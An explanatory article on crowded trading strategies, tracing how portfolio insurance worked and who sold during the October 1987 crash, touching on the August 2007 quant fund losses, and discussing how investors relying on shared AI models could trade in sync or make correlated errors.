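# Crowded trading strategies in October 1987 and August 2007, and what they show about AI investors that share models

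## What is a crowded trading strategy, and what happened in 1987 and 2007?

A trading strategy is crowded when so many investors follow it that their combined trades move the prices each of them relies on. An investor who follows a strategy alone can usually get out at close to the current price, but in a crowd, each investor who gets out worsens the price for the others. Two episodes in the American stock market are the standard examples. In October 1987 a group of large institutions sold because prices were falling, and prices fell further. In August 2007 funds that picked stocks by statistical rules lost heavily within the same few days, while most other investors noticed little. Neither involved AI in today's sense, but both bear on what could happen if many investors let a few AI models make their decisions.

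### Some market terms

An investor who owns a stock and profits when it rises is *long*. A *short seller* borrows shares, sells them, and must later buy them back to return them. A short seller who sells at $50 gains $10 a share if they buy back at $40, but loses $15 a share if they buy back at $65. Short sellers close their positions by buying, so when many of them do it at once, they push the price up.

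*Leverage* means borrowing to hold positions larger than one's own capital. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, give the example of a portfolio with $100 million of long positions and $100 million of short positions that earns $2 million in a day. That is a 2 percent return for a fund with $100 million of its own capital, but an 8 percent return for a fund with $25 million. If the portfolio lost $2 million instead, the smaller fund would lose 8 percent of its capital.

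Lenders protect themselves with *margin*, the collateral that a borrower leaves with a broker. Brokers recalculate each account daily and issue a *margin call* when the borrower's own stake drops below a required level. The borrower must then pay in more, or the broker may sell the positions. Suppose an investor buys $100 of stock, half of it with borrowed money, and the broker requires the investor's stake to stay above a quarter of the stock's value. If the stock falls to $60, the stake is worth $10 and the requirement is $15, so the investor must find $5 or sell some of the stock. A fall in price can therefore force a sale even if the investor still likes the stock. In the futures markets of 1987, an investor who got a margin call during the day had only an hour to pay, according to *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007). Selling or closing positions to reduce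 borrowing is called *deleveraging*.

*Index futures* are contracts to exchange the value of a stock index, such as the S&P 500, at a later date. A pension fund with $1 billion in shares can halve its exposure to the market by selling $500 million of index futures in a few orders, without selling any of its hundreds of stocks. Futures and stock prices normally stay close because traders called index arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Heavy selling of futures therefore soon leads to heavy selling of stocks.

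A *market maker* stands ready to buy and sell stock, and holds the shares it buys briefly until a buyer arrives. If it buys 1,000 shares at $49.95 and sells them ten minutes later at $50.05, it earns $100. If no buyer arrives and the price drops by a dollar, it loses about $1,000 and has reason to offer less for the next thousand shares.

How much the next sale moves the price is a matter of *liquidity*, the ability to trade a large amount quickly without moving the price much. *Price impact* is the change in price that a trade of a given size causes. A $10 million sale of shares in one of the world's largest companies might leave no visible trace, while the same sale in a small company might knock several percent off the price. Researchers often reduce this to one number. In the simulated market that Ross, So and colleagues (2026) built for *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*,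 the price changes in each round by

δ × (shares bought − shares sold) ÷ number of traders.

A small δ stands for a deep market, which can absorb a lot of selling, and a large δ for a thin one.

### Every sale has a buyer

*Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (Volpati, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2020) begins with a puzzle about crowded strategies. Every purchase is also a sale of the same size, so if a thousand funds have bought a stock, why isn't the other side of those trades just as crowded?

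*Radical Complexity* (Bouchaud, 2021) describes a trade as crowded when the investors on one side are more prone to act in sync than those on the other. Suppose fifty similar hedge funds own a stock. They may have bought it from retiring employees, a founder paying for a divorce and an insurer with claims to meet. Those sellers had unrelated reasons and sold on different days, so no event will bring them all back to buy on the same afternoon, but a single event could easily make all fifty funds sell at once. Crowding therefore depends on whether the holders would all want to trade the same way at the same moment, which cannot be judged from the number of holders alone.

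Even a careful manager can underestimate the loss from leaving a crowded trade by considering only their own fund's sales. Suppose ten funds each hold $100 million of a stock, and selling $100 million lowers its price by 1 percent. Each manager expects to lose about 1 percent when selling. If all ten sell together and the effects simply add up, the price falls by about 10 percent. Measured price impact tends to grow more slowly than the amount sold, so the true figure would probably be lower, but still far above 1 percent. If the funds have also borrowed, the fall leads to margin calls, which lead to more sales.

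A crowded strategy can still be a good investment. Bouchaud's example of the most crowded trade is owning stocks, which has crashed many times but still paid well over the long run. He thinks this is because investors demand a reward for bearing the crashes. Crowding can also cause losses without a panic. "Value" strategies buy stocks that look cheap against the company's accounts and short those that look expensive. Bouchaud estimates that if investors gradually withdrew $250 billion from these strategies over a year, typical value funds would lose about 20 percent from price impact alone. Volpati and colleagues count cascading losses as only one of the harms of crowding. More routinely, it reduces profits because more people are chasing the same opportunity, and raises trading costs because they all place their orders at about the same time.

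The effect of a crowded strategy also depends on how it responds to prices. Buying assets that look cheap pushes their prices up until they are no longer bargains, but selling assets that have fallen pushes their prices down further, which gives everyone using the same rule another reason to sell.

### The two episodes in brief

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell 22.6 percent, compared with 12.8 percent on the worst day of the 1929 crash. The decline had begun the Wednesday before, after bad trade figures and a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Falling prices then triggered sales by institutions that used *portfolio insurance*, a strategy of selling stocks as prices fall and buying as they rise, meant to keep a portfolio's value above a set floor. Other traders anticipated these sales and sold first.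 The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), set up by President Reagan, concluded that the market's apparent liquidity had been an illusion once "everyone showed up on the same side of the market at once". How much of the fall portfolio insurance caused is still disputed.

From August 7 to 9, 2007, many *quant funds* took the worst losses in their history. These funds buy some stocks and short others according to statistical rules, and aim to be unaffected by moves in the overall market. Press reports put some of the most reliable ones down 5 to 30 percent for the month so far. The stock market did not crash as it had in 1987. By the daily figures that Khandani and Lo list, the S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, fell almost 3 percent on Thursday, and ended the week up about 1.5 percent. Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds closed their positions in a hurry,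 perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere, and that the resulting price changes caused losses at every fund with a similar portfolio. They stress that their evidence is indirect, because the funds do not disclose their trades.

### Sharing a rule, holdings or a model

The investors who sold in 1987 were different institutions with different portfolios, but they had all committed to the same rule, which was to sell as prices fell. They all saw the market price at the same time, so the rule led them to sell on the same day. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a former member of the task force's staff says the trouble was that the firm that devised the rule and its imitators sold it to too many investors. The rule might have worked well enough for one pension fund in a large market.

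Sharing *holdings* can hurt an investor who has no plan to sell. If two funds own the same stocks and one has to sell them to raise cash, their prices fall and the other fund loses money that day. This is central to Khandani and Lo's account of 2007, in which the portfolios that overlapped most with the one being sold did worst. Short positions also spread the losses. When the fund in trouble buys back the stocks it had shorted, their prices rise and everyone else who is short those stocks loses money.

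Investors who share a *model* rely on the same or closely related software at an earlier step, the judgement about what to buy. Two managers who have never met might each give the same company report to the same AI model, ask whether the shares are worth having, and get much the same answer. Quant funds already had something similar. Khandani and Lo point out that different kinds of managers used portfolio software from the same few vendors, which could leave them exposed to the same risks. That software did a narrow job, whereas a general AI model can read the news, choose the stocks, decide when to sell them and write the risk report. A shared model can therefore lead investors to hold the same stocks and to trade as if they followed the same rule, even if nobody has written one down. Supervisors in 1987 could at least ask a fund whether it used portfolio insurance, but it is harder to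 find out how a fund's AI model would react to future news.

### Acting at once, and missing the same error

Shared models could lead everyone to act at the same moment, or lead everyone who should have caught a mistake to miss it. People worried about shared models often treat these as one danger, but either can happen without the other.

Portfolio insurance shows how investors can do damage by acting together even when none of them has misread anything. Prices were falling, and the rule required the sales. A second analyst checking any single order against the rule would have approved it. The harm came from the combined orders, and no single institution's records showed the total.

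Suppose an analyst misreads one company report in ten, and so does the reviewer who checks the analyst's work. If their mistakes are unrelated, both misread the same report only one time in a hundred. If they misread the same reports, the reviewer catches none of the analyst's mistakes. Statisticians call such shared mistakes *correlated errors*. An *independent check* is a person, firm, rule or model whose errors are unrelated to those of the thing it checks. An AI model from a different company is not necessarily an independent check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used test, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers.

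The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) also separates the two dangers. For lending and insurance, it warns that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and misprice credit. For markets, it warns that firms could take similar positions and then behave alike under stress. These dangers need different remedies, because making funds sell more slowly does not help with a loan that every bank's model has misjudged, and a better reviewer does not stop ten funds from selling at once.

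AI investors running on a few models raise both questions because the same model may suggest trades at a hundred funds and also review those suggestions. Markets also have a check of their own, which is other investors. When one fund wrongly decides that a company is in trouble and sells, someone with a different opinion buys, and the mistake costs the fund money without moving the price much. If most investors take their opinions from the same source, they can make the same mistake and sell together, and the buyer with a different opinion may not be there. Agreement can also help. In the simulations by Ross and colleagues, AI traders that behaved alike brought prices closer to true value when the information they shared was right, and drove prices away from it when the information was wrong.

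Nobody has yet seen a crash of this kind, and people in the business disagree about how near the conditions for one are. The Bank of England's 2025 paper found no sign that autonomous AI trading models were in widespread use. By April 2026, the Bank was testing for "herding" among AI agents that could make selloffs worse, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In November, its Financial Policy Committee examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported. The traders in St. Clair's *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (2026) are more skeptical about AI agents. They expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents could go rogue and because it helps to know the people on the other end of the phone.

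## How did portfolio insurance work, and what did it assume about other investors?

Portfolio insurance began as a way to copy a *put option*, which gives its owner the right to sell a stock at a set price (the *strike price*) up to a given date. Suppose an investor holds shares worth $35 each and buys puts with a strike price of $30. If the shares drop to $20, the investor can still sell them for $30. If they rise, the investor keeps the gain, minus the cost of the puts.

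A pension fund in the early 1980s could not easily buy this protection for a whole portfolio. Bruce Jacobs, an investment manager and the strategy's most persistent critic, recounts in *Capital Ideas and Market Realities* (1997) that exchanges offered puts only for short periods and at standard strike prices, and that regulators limited how many one investor could hold.

### From option theory to pension funds

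In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the price of an option. Robert Merton, who refined their argument, showed that a trader could reproduce an option's payoff by holding the right mix of stock and cash and adjusting it as the stock price moved. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* describes how Hayne Leland, a finance professor at Berkeley, concluded in 1976 that an investor who wanted a put option could copy it by trading this way instead of buying one.

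In the early 1980s, Leland founded Leland O'Brien Rubinstein (LOR) with his colleague Mark Rubinstein and John O'Brien, who came from the finance industry, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *Mark Rubinstein*, a memorial by Leland. LOR sold the strategy to pension funds and other institutions. By January 1983, Kidder Peabody and Wilshire were selling their own versions, and Jacobs, then at Prudential, had described the whole group to his employer in a memo, *Portfolio Insulation* (Jacobs, 1983).

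LOR advertised "a guaranteed equity investment". *The Marketing of Portfolio Insurance and the Magnification of Market Risk* (Jacobs, 2001) quotes an LOR advertisement that gave results for a dollar invested over the ten years to 1981. The dollar would have grown to $1.89 in the S&P 500, $2.18 in Treasury bills and $2.61 in LOR's mix of the two. These results were simulated, and stocks did worse than Treasury bills that decade, so a strategy that often held cash was bound to look good. In Jacobs's own simulation of 1928 to 1982, the insured investor ended up far poorer than one who held only stocks.

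Pension funds had other reasons to buy portfolio insurance. A new accounting rule made companies disclose more about their pension plans, and the sellers offered the strategy as a way to keep swings in the pension fund out of company profits, according to *Jacobs Blames Portfolio Insurance*. Having two Berkeley professors among LOR's founders also helped.

Portfolio insurance spread slowly at first and then quickly. For *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions as Factors in the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, Shiller (1988) searched a database of business periodicals and found six references to the strategy in 1985, 41 in 1986 and 36 in 1987 before the crash. By October 1987 it covered $60 billion to $90 billion of stock, an amount that had more than quadrupled that year, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms. That was roughly 2 percent of the value of all American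 shares. Leland's memorial gives a higher figure of $100 billion.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If the total more than quadrupled to at most $90 billion, it began the year below $23 billion. But LOR alone reported $54 billion of insured assets in early 1987, according to Jacobs's reading of its regulatory filings. The two counts probably covered different things.

Shiller doubts that portfolio insurance changed behavior as much as the sums involved suggest, because investors had always sold stock to cut their losses. In his survey just after the crash, 10.2 percent of institutional investors had some policy of selling after a fall, but only 5.5 percent used portfolio insurance. Some of its customers might have sold anyway. But Shiller allows that the publicity around it may also have persuaded more investors to sell as prices fell.

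### Copying a put with stock and cash

Take an investor who wants to own one share and a put on it. Under the Black–Scholes formula, for a stock that pays no dividends, the put is worth

K·e^(−rT)·N(−d₂) − S·N(−d₁).

Here S is the stock price now, K the strike price, T the time in years until the put expires, and r the yearly interest rate on safe cash. The factor e^(−rT) converts a sum due at time T into its value today. N(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve comes out below x, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The remaining two terms are

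d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)·T] ÷ (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T,

where ln is the natural logarithm and σ is the stock's *volatility*, a measure of how widely its returns vary over a year.

Now add the share itself, worth S. Since 1 − N(−d₁) equals N(d₁), the share and the put together are worth

S·N(d₁) + K·e^(−rT)·N(−d₂).

The first term is an amount of stock and the second an amount of cash. An investor who holds those amounts, and keeps adjusting them, in theory has the same thing as a share with a put. When S falls, d₁ and N(d₁) fall too, so the investor must hold fewer shares. When S is far below K, nearly everything is in cash, which earns interest and grows to about K, the strategy's floor, by the end date.

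Suppose the strike price is $100, the put has a year to run, cash earns 5 percent and volatility is 20 percent. The formula then gives these holdings:

| Stock price | Held in stock | Held in cash | Share in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | $87.53 | $25.25 | 78% |
| $100 | $63.68 | $41.89 | 60% |
| $90 | $38.68 | $61.53 | 39% |
| $80 | $17.75 | $79.23 | 18% |

With the stock at $100, the package costs $105.57, made up of $100 for the share and $5.57 for the put. If the price drops to $90, the stock in the package is worth $57.31, but the formula sets the holding at only $38.68. The investor has to sell the difference of $18.63, almost a third of that stock, regardless of where they expect the price to go next.

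In practice, most portfolio insurers sold index futures instead of their clients' shares. Several of the large insurers had no access to those shares.

### The constant-proportion rule

A different technique reaches a similar result without option theory. The investor picks a floor, F, below which the portfolio must not fall, and a multiple, m. If V is the portfolio's current value, the amount to hold in stock is

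E = m × (V − F).

The difference V − F is the *cushion*, the money the investor can afford to lose. This rule requires the investor to choose m, but not to set an end date or estimate volatility.

Say the market returns R, where a 10 percent fall is R = −0.1. The stock holding changes from E to E + E·R. The cushion also changes by E·R, so the rule now calls for a holding of E + m·E·R. The investor must therefore trade the difference:

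(m − 1) × E × R.

An investor with a portfolio of 100, a floor of 66.7 and a multiple of 3 has a cushion of 33.3. Three times that is 100, so the whole portfolio is in stocks. If the market falls 10 percent, the portfolio is worth 90 and the cushion is 23.3. The rule now allows only 70 in stocks, so the investor sells 20. After a second 10 percent fall, the investor sells another 14.

This matches the typical model that the Presidential Task Force described, in which a 10 percent fall in the market led to the sale of more than 20 percent of a portfolio. With $60 billion of stock insured, such a fall would lead to more than $12 billion of sales. According to the same report, an investor who traded $10 million on a normal day in 1987 counted as active.

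The sign of m − 1 also determines which investors would buy when insured funds sell. An investor with m = 1 doesn't trade. An ordinary pension fund that always keeps 60 percent of its money in stocks follows the same formula with a floor of zero and m = 0.6, so m − 1 is negative and the fund buys when prices fall. If it has 100 in total, it buys 2.4 after a 10 percent drop. More than eight such funds would have to rebalance at once to absorb the sales of the one insured fund in the example.

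### What has to be true for the floor to hold

Both techniques assume that prices move continuously, so that the investor can trade at every price on the way down. Suppose the stock in the table closes at $100 and then opens at $90. The investor could not sell in between, and the old holdings are now worth $99.20, about a dollar less than the $100.21 the formula requires. The constant-proportion rule can withstand a larger sudden drop. The portfolio stays above its floor after any single drop smaller than 1/m, where m is the multiple. That limit is 33 percent for a multiple of 3 and 20 percent for a multiple of 5.

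For one fund, continuous prices are a fair approximation because its orders are small next to the market's trading. It can sell a little at 99, a little more at 98 and so on. When many funds use the rule, their sales at 99 help push the price to 98, which triggers more sales, and buyers who expect this may wait to buy until the price reaches 94. Such gaps are almost impossible under the Black–Scholes model. MacKenzie and Bamford cite a calculation by Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein that gives the 29 percent drop in index futures on October 19 a probability of 10 to the power of −160.

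The copied put also depends on steady volatility, because volatility (σ) is the only number in the formula that the investor has to guess. Suppose the stock falls from $100 to $90 and then returns to $100. The investor sells about a fifth of a share at $90, buys it back at $100 and loses $2.07. Over the year, losses like this take the place of the price of a put. They should total about $5.57 if volatility is 20 percent, as the investor guessed. If volatility is 40 percent, the put would have been worth $13.15, and copying it costs about that much on average.

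A single insured fund can assume that its own trades don't affect market volatility, but a large group of insured funds widens price swings in both directions and makes the protection more expensive for all of them. The task force put the volatility of American stocks at 17.8 percent for 1987 up to October and 56.9 percent in October. Portfolio insurance was not the only cause of that jump, but any fund that had planned for volatility near 17.8 percent had badly underestimated October's.

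Finally, portfolio insurance assumed that other investors would buy when insured funds sold. A fire insurer can promise to pay for a burned house because most of its other customers' houses are still standing. Portfolio insurance had no insurer, and all the funds needed protection at the same time. Jacobs notes that the firms offering it signed up many funds that would sell in a falling market, but nobody signed up investors who would agree to buy from them. A real put has a seller, who knows about the obligation and charges more when many people want protection. Copied puts had no seller or price to reveal that demand, so potential buyers of stock could not tell how much selling to prepare for. Grossman (1987) pointed out this danger in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*, two months before the crash.

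A single fund that wants to sell can usually find a buyer. The Presidential Task Force thought this everyday experience led the insured funds to adopt a strategy that needed far more liquidity than the market could supply. MacKenzie and Bamford call the general pattern *counterperformativity*, in which using a model helps to destroy the conditions it assumes.

### Feeling insured, and buying more stock

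The task force found that pension funds using portfolio insurance typically moved more of their money into stocks as the market rose. Their managers reasoned that they could sell quickly if the market fell sharply. This buying added to the rise in prices before the crash and left the funds with more stock to sell afterwards.

Sellers of portfolio insurance encouraged funds to take more risk. An LOR advertisement that Jacobs reproduces suggested that an insured fund could put more of its assets into riskier investments and raise its expected return by 1 to 2 percentage points a year. That would have been sensible advice if the floor had been certain to hold. But if a fund moves from half its money in stocks to three quarters because it trusts the floor, and the floor then fails, it is worse off than if it had kept half in stocks without insurance.

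It is hard to say how much extra buying this caused. According to the task force's tables, private pension funds held 51.3 percent of their assets in stocks at the end of 1986 and 53.8 percent by mid-1987, but rising share prices alone could account for the increase, and the figure had been near 70 percent in the early 1970s. The totals for all pension funds neither confirm nor refute the finding, which is based on how insured funds behaved.

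### What sellers and critics said before the crash

Jacobs described most of these weaknesses in his January 1983 memo to Prudential. He warned that a fund might have to sell below the price that triggered the order, and that the technique could fail if its user misjudged volatility. He also warned that if many investors used it, "price movements would tend to snowball". He expected shrewder investors to profit from the resulting mispricing, which would make it profitable to avoid the strategy.

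*The portfolio insurance puzzle* (Jacobs, 1983), a trade press article published that August, showed that a fund could also sell everything and then miss the recovery. In 1933, an insured investor would have sold out early and finished the year with a 5 percent loss, while the S&P 500 gained 54 percent. *Research questioned* (Pensions & Investment Age, 1983), a letter to the editor, soon replied by citing research that showed "precisely the opposite" about long-run returns. The letter disputed how well the strategy paid, which is what a customer would ask about. The risk that selling would snowball was a problem for the whole market, and no single customer had much reason to worry about it.

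LOR's founders wrote about the strategy's limits. In a 1981 article, Rubinstein and Leland acknowledged that a sudden jump in prices could leave no time to adjust the portfolio, though they put this exception to their insurance analogy in a footnote. In 1985 Rubinstein argued that jumps would matter less because an insured portfolio would be mostly in cash by the time one could do damage. This is true after a long decline, but not if the jump comes soon after a market peak, when the fund is mostly in stocks. Leland conceded in 1986 that higher volatility would raise the cost of protection, and added that protection was most valuable in volatile markets.

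Accounts differ on whether LOR told clients any of this. Martin Fridson, who reviewed Jacobs's book for the *Financial Analysts Journal*, said that LOR's presentations before 1987 were candid about volatility. Jacobs, who had sat through several as a prospective client, thought they were not at all candid. Rubinstein's recollection in a 1999 lecture supports Jacobs on price jumps. He said the contract mentioned them in a footnote on page 18, partly because the firm did not think they would happen.

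The founders were slower to see their own size as a problem. "We never believed we would ever be big enough to have an effect," Leland said later. By 1987 they had begun to worry, and he and Rubinstein discussed announcing their trades in advance to reduce the impact.

Afterwards, the two sides disagreed even about how often the floors had failed. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, argued that most programs had kept their minimum returns, although many did worse than expected because trading costs rose and prices jumped. Jacobs wrote that many funds had fallen well below their floors. Customers left, and LOR's insured assets dropped from $54 billion in early 1987 to $8.4 billion a year later and $154 million by early 1989.

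## Who sold in October 1987, and did portfolio insurance drive the fall?

The fullest record of the selling comes from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, often called the Brady commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady. In 60 days, its staff collected records of individual trades from the exchanges, sorted the large traders into groups and talked to hundreds of people in the markets. They could see what each large institution bought and sold, and often when, but much less of what small investors did. Their futures tables account for only 65 to 78 percent of each day's sales.

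The staff also had ties to the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Crunching’ the Numbers Key to Brady Mission*, Brady's executive director came from Harvard Business School and hired three colleagues from there, while other staff came from Wall Street, partly to head off criticism. Kidder Peabody, an early seller of portfolio insurance, was among the firms that lent people or services for free.

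### Wednesday to Friday

At 8:30 a.m. on Wednesday, October 14, the government announced a trade deficit of $15.7 billion for August, about $1.5 billion more than investors had expected. Traders sold the dollar, and the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds rose above 10 percent for the first time in two years, which made stocks less attractive. The same morning, news came of the bill to end tax benefits for takeovers, and speculators who had bought shares in likely takeover targets began to sell them.

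Portfolio insurers (the funds that used the strategy and the firms that traded for them) did not start the decline. According to the task force, the Dow first fell 44 points as traders and institutions reacted to the news. It fell another 45 points around midday, mainly because insurers sold futures. On Thursday the Dow had nearly recovered from early losses by 3:30 p.m., then fell 53 points in the last half hour as insurers and others sold futures. On Friday it fell 108 points, then its largest one-day point drop.

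The task force's figures for the five days are below, in billions of dollars. Futures sales are given as the value of the stock they represent.

| Day | Change in the Dow | Insurers' futures sales | Insurers' stock sales | Stock sales by index arbitrageurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed., Oct. 14 | −95 | 0.53 | no figure | 1.4 |
| Thu., Oct. 15 | −57 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Fri., Oct. 16 | −108 | 2.12 | 0.57 | 1.59 |
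| Mon., Oct. 19 | −508 | 4.04 | 1.75 | 1.77 |
| Tue., Oct. 20 | +102 | 2.82 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

By Friday's close, the market had fallen about 10 percent, enough for the insurers' formulas to call for at least $12 billion of sales. The task force put their actual sales at under $4 billion, which fits the table once their purchases are subtracted. This left a backlog of more than $8 billion, almost four times their futures sales on Friday. One client learned over the weekend that its formula required it to sell 70 percent of its remaining stocks on Monday.

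A few mutual fund groups had a similar problem. Their customers could redeem shares at Friday's closing prices. Redemptions on Friday exceeded the funds' stock sales by $750 million, and more requests came in over the weekend. The funds would also have to sell stock on Monday at whatever price they could get, although they weren't following a formula.

### Selling ahead of the insurers

Anyone who understood portfolio insurance could estimate how much the insurers still had to sell. Suppose a stock trades at $100 and a trader expects insurers to push it down to $94. The trader can sell at $100, wait for the insurers to sell, and buy back at $94. This early sale also lowers the price before the insurers sell, so their formulas require them to sell more.

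The task force concluded that a small number of hedge funds, pension and endowment funds, money managers and investment banks did this. Seven such institutions sold just over $800 million of stock on Thursday, about 9 percent of the New York Stock Exchange's volume. On Friday, seven sold more than $100 million each, and four of them also bought more than $100 million.

The daily totals give this conclusion only weak support. On Friday, the group that the task force called trading-oriented investors sold about $370 million more stock than it bought, but bought about $260 million more futures than it sold. On Monday, it bought about $1.5 billion more than it sold across the two markets. These investors could still have sold ahead, because a trader who sells at 10 a.m. and buys back at 3 p.m. adds to the morning's fall without showing up as a net seller for the day. Evidence for this has to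 come from the timing of trades and from what traders told the staff.

### Monday, October 19

Index arbitrage spread the insurers' futures selling to the stock market. Suppose the stocks in the S&P 500 are worth 280 index points and the futures trade at 275. An arbitrageur buys the futures, sells the stocks and earns the 5-point difference, less costs. Buying the futures supports their price, and selling the stocks pushes stock prices down. Arbitrageurs used DOT, the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system, to sell hundreds of stocks at once.

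DOT held almost $500 million of sell orders before the exchange opened on Monday. Half came from index arbitrageurs, and the rest included orders from a few portfolio insurers whose clients let them sell stocks directly. But the largest seller in the first half hour was a mutual fund group, which sold about $500 million of stock, a quarter of the volume.

With so few buyers, 187 stocks failed to open on time. The published index still used Friday's prices for those stocks, so futures appeared far cheaper than they really were. Arbitrageurs sold stocks because of this apparent discount, planning to buy futures a little later. When the remaining stocks opened, the arbitrageurs found they had sold for much less than expected. From about 10:50 a.m. they rushed to buy futures, and stocks and futures both rallied for about an hour.

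Selling by portfolio insurers then overwhelmed the rally. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2:00 p.m., they sold about $1.3 billion of futures, 41 percent of the volume excluding market makers, and about $900 million of stock. The Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950. The last 100 points of this fall came after reports that the exchange might close, so the insurers' selling was not the only cause.

After 2:00 p.m. the link between the markets began to fail. DOT was running late, so arbitrageurs could no longer count on selling stocks at the price on the screen. Some stopped trading, as did one insured client that had sold just under $1.1 billion of stock through DOT since mid-morning. The stock market briefly recovered. But the arbitrageurs had also been buying futures, and without them futures fell as much as 20 index points below the reported value of the stocks. Potential stock buyers saw the low futures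 prices as a sign that stocks had further to fall. The Dow dropped from about 2,000 at 2:45 p.m. to 1,738 at the close.

The Dow lost 508 points over the whole day. Portfolio insurers sold the equivalent of $4 billion in futures, over 40 percent of the volume excluding market makers, and three of them sold $2.8 billion of that. In the stock market, the task force put the sales of three insurers at just under $2 billion, although its table of large institutions shows only $1.75 billion for all portfolio insurers. On either figure, insurers' sales made up about 14 percent of the roughly $41 billion traded in the two markets.

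The task force estimated that the formulas required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over the whole episode. The sales in the table add up to just under $14 billion, so much of the required selling never took place, partly because some clients overrode their models.

### Tuesday, October 20

Before trading began on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with the cash it needed. The Dow rose almost 200 points in the first hour. Then portfolio insurers and other traders resumed selling futures, and between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. the S&P 500 contract fell 27 percent. The New York Stock Exchange had barred brokers from using DOT, its automated order system, for index arbitrage on their own account, so hardly anyone was buying futures while selling stocks. At the low, futures prices implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the Dow itself was still just above 1,700.

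The task force considered this the most dangerous point of the week. Some stocks had stopped trading, and rumors spread that clearinghouses, which guarantee that both sides of a trade get paid, were about to fail. The rumors were false, but two New York investment banks waited until late afternoon for about $1.5 billion from the Chicago clearinghouse.

At 12:15 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in S&P 500 futures. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed just after 1:00 p.m., portfolio insurers began selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. Around 2:00 p.m., announcements that large companies would buy back their own shares started a recovery that lasted until the close, and the Dow ended the day up 102 points.

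The halt is the closest evidence of how stocks behaved when insurers could not sell futures. In *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, Miller, Hawke and colleagues (1988), whom the Chicago exchange had appointed, instead credited the recovery to the buybacks and the Federal Reserve. Their explanation fits the lasting rise after 2:00 p.m. better than the earlier rise, which began when the futures market closed. Still, some companies had already announced buybacks that morning, and a single 45-minute rally in such a volatile market is weak evidence for either side.

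### The futures regulator's objection

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, disagreed with much of this account. Its staff and the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market's regulator, jointly collected timed trading data from the major brokers and from institutions that hedged with futures. The CFTC's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity During October* (1988) used this data to test what it called the cascade theory, in which portfolio insurers sell futures, arbitrageurs pass the selling on to stocks, and the lower stock prices make insurers sell again.

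The timing of the selling did not fit the claim that portfolio insurance drove the fall. Portfolio insurers and other institutions sold futures all day on Monday, but the CFTC staff found that their heaviest selling did not coincide with the steepest falls in futures prices, nor their lightest selling with the recoveries. On Friday, the institutions spread their selling over the day, while most of the index arbitrage came in the last hour.

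The task force's own figures for Monday show some of the same mismatch between insurers' selling and the fall in prices. Insurers sold about 4,300 futures contracts an hour between 11:40 a.m. and 2:00 p.m., and about 4,000 an hour in the last hour and a half of futures trading. Yet the Dow fell more than twice as fast late in the day. According to the task force, the same amount of selling pushed prices down further because arbitrageurs and other buyers had left. If traders had also sold ahead of the insurers, part of the fall would have come before the insurers' orders.

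Both explanations are plausible, but they make the causal claim hard to refute, because a fall before, during or after an insurer's sale can count as evidence for it. Miller and colleagues also had trouble testing the claim. They asked the exchange's staff to compare price changes with the trading of pension funds and broker-dealers in 15-minute intervals on October 19 and 20, and the staff found no statistically reliable relation. But the test could have missed all but a strong and regular effect, because two days contain only about fifty such intervals and the test covered all pension funds, not just insured ones. The committee also wrote that no reliable method exists for tracing price changes in active markets to particular sellers, which limits what its own test can prove.

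The CFTC staff also built a substitute index for each day that reduced the influence of old stock prices, and found that much of Monday morning's record discount of futures to stocks was an illusion. This undermined the popular story that futures prices fell first and dragged stocks down. *The MMI Cash-Futures Spread On October 19, 1987*, an academic study of a smaller index, supports the CFTC's finding. It traces the discount in the first two hours to Friday's prices still in the index, and most of the later gap to prices changing so fast that the futures and index figures described different moments.

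The task force agreed about the opening, so the dispute is mainly about the afternoon. Even a false discount can do harm. On Monday morning, arbitrageurs had $250 million of sell orders waiting because they believed the discount on their screens was real.

The CFTC's last main argument was that prices did not bounce back. If forced selling had pushed stocks below what investors thought they were worth, buyers should have returned once the selling stopped. But the Dow fell 157 points on October 26, with no reported index arbitrage trades, and finished only 55 points above its October 19 close. The staff concluded that a massive change in investors' perceptions had caused the collapse.

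How much of Monday's loss the market recovered depends on the date chosen. According to the task force, the Dow later settled between 1,900 and 2,000, regaining between a third and half of the loss. That is roughly what one would expect if forced selling had temporarily deepened a fall that investors otherwise accepted. It does not prove that portfolio insurers caused the part that reversed, because frightened investors can also change their minds. The insurers could also have contributed to the part that lasted, because a fall of 22.6 percent in a day is itself a reason to think that stocks are riskier than they seemed.

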